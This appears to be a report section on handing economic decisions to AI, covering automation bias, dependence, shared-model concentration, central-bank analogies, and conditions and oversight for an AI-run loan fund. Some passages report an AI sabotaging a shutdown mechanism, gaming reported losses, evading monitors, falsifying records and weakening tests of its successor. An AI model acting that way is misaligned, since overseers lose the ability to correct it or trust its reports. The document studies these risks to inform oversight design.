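Experiments suggest that people check less when checking is tiresome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the errors if a correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. They had little at stake, and according to the report, such effects vary with the task and with how accountable people are.

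One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced over-reliance, but that people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. A company that chose software by staff preference would probably get the version that makes its staff less careful.

Deference can also wear off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Megan Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old decisions. Judges are experienced and used to relying on their own judgement, so this may be less likely to happen with a new employee who has 300 loan applications to review.

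*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some of this evidence is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues connect this inattention and shortcut-taking to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails.

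Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of skill among doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

Skills can also disappear because nobody learns them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work they think AI will soon do, and firms to stop paying for the training. A bank could then run short of loan officers before its AI was good enough to replace them, which would give the bank another reason to rely on the AI.

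### The price of going back

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare a future economy's dependence on AI to today's dependence on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. They expect this dependence to reinforce itself, because AI-run operations move faster and become more complicated, so people need more AI to keep up with them. Each step saves some time or money, and nobody ever decides to give up control.

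Suppose a bakery chain's purchasing AI prefers suppliers that it finds easy to deal with, which costs the owner $200 a day, or $365,000 over five years. In the first year, her staff still know the other suppliers, and going back to human buyers would disrupt the business for two days and cost $40,000, so she does it. After ten years, those staff would have left, and going back might take a month at $20,000 a day, or $600,000. Keeping the AI for another five years would then cost her less than replacing it, even though its preference had grown no stronger and she still had every right to switch it off.

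By then she might have a cheaper option, which is to replace her AI with a competitor's in a week for $140,000. She would regain control over her suppliers but would still depend on AI in general as much as before. Whether reversal becomes too expensive therefore depends partly on how many substitutes there are.

High costs also don't make a loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so dependence alone doesn't qualify. A country where people had forgotten how to buy flour without AI could train new buyers in a few years, if its government or companies would pay for the training and the AI-run part of the economy didn't stop them.

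### Would shareholders still be in charge?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, doubts that owning capital would keep people in charge. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which before the Industrial Revolution dominated politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Over the next century or two, the aristocracy lost most of its power, in many countries peacefully. The best returns came from factories and railways, which landowners often understood poorly, and newcomers built fortunes by reinvesting their profits.

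Small losses would add up in the same way. If people's share of all wealth shrank by 1% in each round of investment, they would keep about 90% of their original share after ten rounds but only 37% after a hundred. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. Millidge thinks people might live very well throughout, as many descendants of aristocrats do, but have much less power over what happens.

The strongest reply is that the aristocrats lost out to other people, who could own property. A factory owner could keep his profits, buy a second factory and stand for parliament. An AI cannot legally own the bakery it manages, so money that one investor fails to capture goes to another person or to a company that people own. Investors can also spread their money over thousands of companies through an index fund, whereas a landowner's wealth was tied up in land. Millidge answers that index funds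 miss the youngest companies, where much of the growth happens, but those companies have human founders too.

This reply holds as long as the law keeps AIs from owning property, directly or through a company with no human owner. Even then, ownership protects people's wealth better than their say in how companies use it. Shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, but they can see the profits and replace a board that fails to deliver them. If AIs ran every company, shareholders who disliked one AI might only be able to replace it with another they understood no better. They could probably still steer companies towards profit, but would find it much harder to stop a profitable practice they never heard about. Most people would have even less influence, because the richest 10% of American households own close to 90% of the shares that households hold.

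### Thousands of firms, one model

Suppose a thousand bakery chains let the same AI model choose their suppliers. The model's developer controls those choices if it can change them and knows which way they will go. An update that made the model favour large mills would redirect orders at all thousand chains overnight, without any of their managers deciding to switch. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, quotes one who worries that if people delegate key decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, the owners of those companies gain "de facto influence". The developer has less power if the chains can move to another model within a day, though they would first have to notice that something had changed.

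The model itself would gain control only if its choices followed an aim that neither the developer nor the chains had given it, and they could not easily correct it. Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could begin inside an AI company. AI agents already help prepare training data and test new models. An agent with aims of its own could pass them on to its successor and weaken the tests that would have revealed them. The developer, believing the new model was safe, would then send it to all thousand chains. This is still a hypothetical scenario, and Pistillo and colleagues report that people at the leading companies still decide whether to release models.

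In many cases nobody would gain control. The chains could all make the same mistake, like the banks that all refuse to lend to the same sound bakery, without the developer intending it or the model benefiting from it. The developer gains power over the chains only once it knows about the mistake and can choose whether to correct it.

### Reasons to expect people to keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. They also argue that people can stay in control without inspecting every action. Engineers already manage systems too fast for anyone to follow, by limiting what they can reach and building in automatic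 stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and monitoring AI.

They also dispute the step about competition, arguing that a company that deploys AI it can't control will often lose money. Self-driving cars fit their account. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian along a street, while Cruise's more cautious competitor, Waymo, kept growing.

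Liability strengthens this incentive. When the Dutch authority objected to automated suspensions, Uber got the fine. Companies therefore have a reason to employ people who understand their software and can stop it. The law works best when someone can point to a breach or an injury, so it would do less about a slow decline in household influence, for which no particular person could sue.

Rival AIs provide another check. A bank can use one developer's model to look for errors in another's, and competition makes it harder for any single system to dominate. This is a good safeguard against one AI taking over, but a weaker one against the drift that Kulveit and colleagues warn of, in which the economy as a whole could move away from what people want even if every AI does what its owner asks.

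People also like to decide things for themselves and will pay to do so. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. A baker with similar tastes would turn down an AI manager that raised her profit by 5%, but probably not one that doubled it. Shareholders of a large chain would have less reason to turn down either manager, because they never made the decisions themselves.

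### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Hardly anyone publishes such figures. The few available suggest that most of the economy has delegated little to AI, while the companies that build it have delegated a lot.

Census Bureau surveys find that only a minority of US businesses use AI at all. But at Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Pistillo et al., 2026). Leading here means completing the work with only high-level human supervision. Pistillo and colleagues infer that decisions such as safety assessments are increasingly passing to AI. The 26% figure doesn't show this, and they also find that people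 still set the overall direction.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to who directs the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026, but it leads a far smaller share of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, but to different degrees depending on the task.

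People review very little of the AI's activity for safety. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. This doesn't count engineers who read the code they asked for. A small sample can be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases. A company could test this by planting known violations and counting how many reach a person.

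An override rate alone doesn't show whether people control the result. Suppose loan officers at two banks each reject 2% of an AI's recommendations. At the first bank, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the officers catch every mistake. At the second, it is wrong 10% of the time and the officers catch only a fifth of the mistakes, so only the first bank's officers control the result.

Labour's share of income would show whether people are losing the influence that comes from being needed. As a share of gross domestic income, US employees' pay and benefits have fallen from almost 60% around 1970 to about half. This measure is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues use. Much of the fall came before today's AI, and factors such as the long decline in union membership may have contributed.

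The disruption from switching off an AI system is the hardest factor to estimate from outside a company, because it depends on what the staff still know how to do. A company could measure it by turning the system off for a day and recording how much output fell and how long recovery took. An accidental outage of a widely used model lets every business that depends on it measure the same things, but few publish the results.

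## Conditions for delegating economic control

Governments sometimes delegate economic power and specify how they can take it back. In May 1997, Britain's Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates, a decision that had belonged to the finance minister. The government still chooses the inflation target, currently 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can overrule the Bank, but the order lapses unless Parliament approves it.

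### Why politicians gave up interest rates

As Kydland and Prescott argued, a government is tempted to break a promise of low inflation. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), credit the economist Kenneth Rogoff with the standard remedy, which is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation and doesn't answer to voters afterwards.

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries and found lower inflation, without slower growth, where central banks were more independent. That doesn't prove independence was the cause, since a public that hates inflation is also more likely to want an independent bank. Turkey's central bank became less independent as President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors in under two years and pressed for lower interest rates while prices rose. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, although energy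 costs also contributed.

Summers later had doubts. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, quotes him as saying that the commitment argument loses its force when inflation is too low, and that decisions about who gets credit are political. Tucker replies that elected politicians would have struggled to stimulate the economy after 2008, because low rates hurt savers and many savers vote. He adds that a government in charge of the money supply could raise funds through inflation without asking the legislature for a tax. The inflation of 2021 to 2023 has also revived the commitment argument.

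Party interest may also have influenced decisions to delegate control of interest rates. In Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker suggests that right-wing parties leave rates to politicians because they expect the left to mishandle them and lose votes. A left-wing government can protect itself by handing control of rates to an independent central bank.

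### Tucker's test for unelected power

Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise alone doesn't justify handing over a decision, because experts can publish advice and let elected politicians decide. The same applies to an AI that forecasts inflation better than a committee does, since the committee can read the AI's forecasts and still make the decision itself.

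Tucker's book therefore requires more, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints its seven conditions. The legislature must be able to specify the goal and oversee progress towards it. Society's preferences about the goal must be fairly stable, and politicians must have trouble committing to it themselves. The available tools should work, and there should be experts outside the agency to judge their use. Officials must not make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values, and they must care enough about their reputations to stick to the goal.

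Price stability does well on this test because almost no one advocates high inflation. Environmental policy does worse because people disagree about its aims. Tax and social security fail because they consist mostly of deciding who pays and who receives. The boundary is blurred, since raising interest rates also moves money from borrowers to savers. Tucker accepts that only the political process can decide which questions are political.

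He also has rules for designing an agency. If it has several goals, the law should rank them. A committee of equals should decide by vote, partly because open disagreement helps the public judge the decision. Twelve copies of one AI model might disagree very little. Any power to overrule the agency should be explicit in law, and politicians should use it openly. The agency should also try to consult elected representatives before using a legal power in a way nobody had imagined. An AI may need this rule more than a central banker does, because it can search through far more legal but unexpected options.

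### Which tasks suit appointed experts

Alesina and Tabellini reach some of the same conclusions by considering officials' ambitions. In their model, results depend on an official's ability, effort and luck. A politician works to win re-election and gains nothing from doing better than that requires. An appointed expert wants to look as able as possible to colleagues and future employers.

If ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 1 and the two officials value their rewards equally, an extra unit of effort is worth 0.5 to the expert and about 0.28 to the politician. Doubling the standard deviation of ability raises the expert's figure to 0.8 and lowers the politician's to 0.18. Good results become stronger evidence of talent, so the expert has more reason to produce them, while effort makes less difference to the politician's chance of re-election. Experts therefore suit difficult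 technical tasks, where ability varies widely.

It is harder to decide whether politicians or experts should divide money. A politician with three voters can win a majority by giving half the money to each of two and nothing to the third. Alesina and Tabellini find that an expert does better if a fair division can be defined in advance and the expert can be trusted to follow it. They cite a study of India, where a non-political commission's transfers to states matched equity goals better than a political commission's. Tucker would still leave big distributive choices to elected politicians, even if experts divided the money well. A working-paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds that politicians do better when the public may change its mind, or when a policy has to compensate the people who lose from it.

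An AI has no election to win or future employer to impress. Its developer wants sales and the officials who chose it have careers to protect, but they don't make the decisions. Other arrangements would have to replace the incentive to perform well that ambition gives a central banker.

### Eight conditions, applied to a loan fund

A government might want an AI to choose the borrowers for a public fund that makes 4,000 loans a year to small firms, averaging $25,000 each.

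The AI needs an objective from a body with the right to set one, which here is the legislature. The legislature might tell the fund to lose no more than 3% of the money and, within that limit, to create as many jobs as possible in poor districts. If the law said only "support the economy", the AI or its developer would have to decide what that meant. Even a clear law can go wrong if a contractor turns it into a score that no legislator checks.

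People also have to be able to measure the results. If an AI runs a loan fund meant to create jobs, it could pick firms that were about to hire anyway, so counting the jobs they add would overstate the fund's effect. To measure that effect, the fund could take 400 borderline applicants and lend to 200 of them at random. If the borrowers add five jobs each and the other firms add four, the loans created about 200 of the borrowers' 1,000 new jobs.

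Auditors need records of what information the AI had, what it decided and which version of the software was running. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents may be able to erase or falsify their records, so someone other than the AI should hold them. Even complete records may not show why the AI refused a loan, since its written explanation may not match how it reached the decision. An auditor can rerun the application with one fact changed, such as the postcode, and see whether the decision changes.

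A person or firm must be liable for harm an AI causes. Arbel and colleagues discuss linking each AI's actions to a person, which they compare to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Identifying that person may not be enough. Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that an employer is usually liable only for acts within the authority she gave or appeared to give. The government could close this gap with a contract that makes the developer liable even for harm it did not foresee. If the government made the fund liable instead, the fund might be unable to retrain the model that caused the harm.

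Liability also works only if the developer has enough capital to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $5 million, and each year there is a 1% chance of an error that costs other people $50 million. A $200,000 test would remove the risk. The test is worth paying for because it prevents an average of $500,000 of harm a year. But the developer can lose at most $5 million, so its average loss is only $50,000 a year and it saves money by skipping the test. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies requires a minimum amount of cash for this reason, and insurance could serve the same purpose if insurers had enough experience to price it.

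An override is usable only if someone has the authority, information and time to stop the AI. A lending fund, for example, could hold each payment for two days and require a signature on loans above $250,000. Stock exchanges pause trading for a similar reason, to give people time to act. The person in charge must also be able to recognise a bad loan, or the delay is of little use.

Applicants need a right of appeal like the one platform workers in the EU are gaining. Parson's version includes an explanation, an independent review, and correction or compensation. But people appeal only against errors they notice. A baker will know if the AI refuses her a loan, but if it charges her an extra percentage point on $50,000, she may never find out that she is overpaying by $500 a year. A successful appeal also corrects only one case unless the reviewer can reopen similar ones.

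Finally, the fund needs another way to lend if it withdraws the AI. It could keep ten loan officers and give them a randomly chosen tenth of the applications. That costs money, but it keeps the officers in practice and lets the fund compare their loans with the AI's. The arrangement fails if the officers quietly use the same AI.

### Choosing what to aim for

The legislature may not be able to agree on what the loan fund should aim for. Suppose three members rank three goals:

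- Anna prefers jobs, then exports, then clean air.
- Ben prefers exports, then clean air, then jobs.
- Carla prefers clean air, then jobs, then exports.

When three voters must choose jobs, exports or clean air as an economic goal, a majority may prefer a different goal whichever one they choose. This happens if two prefer jobs to exports, two prefer exports to clean air, and two prefer clean air to jobs. If they vote on jobs against exports first, jobs wins and then loses to clean air. If they start with exports against clean air, exports wins and then loses to jobs. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore pick the winner, and an AI that drafted the agenda would have that power.

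In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always do all of the following:

- put the options in a consistent order
- respect a preference that everyone shares
- compare any two options using only how people rank those two
- avoid letting one person dictate the result

A faster computer cannot get around this, because Arrow's theorem rules out the method itself, however long the calculation takes.

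Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out democratic choice. One way around it is to measure how strongly people feel about the options as well as how they rank them, but then somebody must decide how to compare one person's gain with another's. Another is to vote on a single number, such as a tax rate. If each voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote.

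Parson comes close to this second approach. He suggests that four numbers could describe most of what his imaginary planner, Max, should aim for: how much extra weight to give worse-off people, how much to discount the future, how strongly to avoid risk, and how to weigh consumption against things like the environment. He notes that markets avoid these choices because the usual claim that they are efficient doesn't involve comparing one person's welfare with another's.

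Small changes in how costs and benefits are weighted have large effects. Suppose a policy imposes a $300 cost on someone earning $100,000 a year and gives $100 to someone earning $20,000. If every dollar counts equally, the policy does more harm than good. If a dollar counts in inverse proportion to income, the poorer person's $100 counts as much as $500 to the richer one, and the policy does more good than harm. Similarly, $1 million of damage in 50 years counts as about $608,000 today at a discount rate of 1%, but about $87,000 at 5%.

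Parson thinks a legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set the four numbers and revise them periodically. That would give voters more say over the aims of economic policy than they have now. But when people vote on all four numbers together, majorities can again prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and separate votes on each number may produce a combination that few people like.

Parson worries more about capture. Anyone who could bias Max's decisions even slightly would gain enormous power, and the bias might look like a neutral calculation. Broad metrics are harder to skew towards one company than detailed rules, but many technical steps lie between those metrics and the price of a loaf, and bias could enter there. Parson would also have personal AI assistants estimate how each person is doing and pass some of that information to Max, so auditors would have to check the assistants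 as well. He advises scepticism about his own suggestion that the objective may be easier to define than people assume.

### Trusting the delegate

An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people who delegated to it intended. For example, an AI managing a loan fund might learn that a loan never counts as a loss if it renews the loan just before the due date. It could then report losses of 2% while 8% of its borrowers were failing to repay. This could happen without any intent to deceive if the AI's training rewarded low reported losses.

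An AI that behaves differently when people are watching would be harder to catch. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A good monitoring record for one version of the AI is therefore weak evidence about the next. The override may need testing too. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

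Some safeguards don't depend on understanding the AI. The fund can keep its money in an account the AI cannot use directly, and a simple program can refuse payments above a daily limit. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for AI agents in fields such as finance, with minimum standards for training and testing. A regulator can test a finished car without seeing inside the factory, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging an advanced AI requires access to its training data and methods, which companies keep secret.

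### What current rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The system's design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

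None of this is binding yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets a date of 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment and credit assessment, according to The National Law Review. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. A system on the market by its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

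The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out much of what an AI would need to control an economy, such as setting interest rates. The credit rules cover scores for individuals, so a fund that lends to companies might fall outside them.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, a loan AI with a 3% loss limit and a jobs target would, if it followed the code, stop at the loss limit even if it had missed the jobs target. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A company can rewrite its own code, and a written ranking works only if training produces a model that follows it.

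### Oversight that exists only on paper

A law that requires human oversight can result in an overseer who approves everything. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. Oversight can make things worse if the AI's developer takes less care because someone will check the output. Genuine oversight may also cost more than it saves. If a thorough review costs $400, reviewing all 4,000 loans costs $1.6 million a year, more than half of the $3 million the fund is allowed to lose.

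But oversight doesn't require approving every decision. Reviewing 300 loans chosen at random costs $120,000. The sample has about a 4% chance of missing every case of a fault that affects 1% of loans, but about a 73% chance if the fault affects one loan in a thousand. Sampling is therefore likely to catch common faults, provided the reviewers recognise them. For rare faults, limits on loan size have to contain the losses and the developer's capital has to cover them. Article 14 allows this kind of design because it requires oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts.

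The case for delegating a decision to an AI is weaker when one rare mistake could do enormous damage. If people cannot check such a decision, limit its effects or reverse it in time, that is a reason to keep the decision with people.

### From a work schedule to a whole economy

The conditions are much easier to meet for some powers than for others.

| Power | Who sets the objective | Can people measure the results? | If the AI fails | Hardest condition |
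|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | Legislature | Yes, but a year or two late | Committee reverses the decision | Paying for harm |
| Company | Owners, within the law | Profit yes, harm to others less so | Owners replace it, if staff can still run the business | Enough capital |
| Work schedule | Employer, within labour law | Mostly, within days | Manager writes the schedule | Appeal before the shift |
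| Economy-wide plan | Legislature, if it can agree | Poorly, with no second economy to compare | Government has to rebuild markets | Objective and working alternative |

Setting work schedules comes closest to meeting all eight conditions. If a bakery's scheduling software publishes shifts two weeks ahead, an employee can object to a bad shift before it does any harm, and a manager can fix it in minutes. The same software would need to meet much stricter conditions before it could dismiss anyone.

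The conditions for delegating control of a company to an AI depend on the company's size. A bakery that fails under AI management may cost its suppliers a few thousand dollars, which the owner's capital can cover. A payments company that fails could stop thousands of other businesses from trading, so its regulator would have reason to demand far more capital and a tested replacement.

Setting interest rates has a clear objective, and a central bank's committee can reverse a bad decision at its next meeting, although the harm may already have begun. Nobody could compensate every borrower for a mistake, but central banks don't do that now either. The case for having an AI set rates is still weak, because an independent central bank already provides much of the commitment that politicians lack, and its committee can use the AI's advice without giving it a vote.

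An economy-wide plan has the most trouble meeting the conditions for delegation. Its objective includes the distributive choices that Tucker wants to leave to elected politicians, and no firm has enough capital to pay for a national mistake. Parson's preferred design, which uses taxes and subsidies, does better than direct orders because a government could remove them and still have a market. However, firms that had invested because of a subsidy would lose money.

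Parson also recognises that a country would want proof before adopting such a system, and that only years of testing could provide it. He suggests starting with small communities that volunteer, or with an AI that allocates capital alongside private investors. Either trial would leave a working alternative in place, but the AI would still be planning with prices from the surrounding market, as Walmart does.
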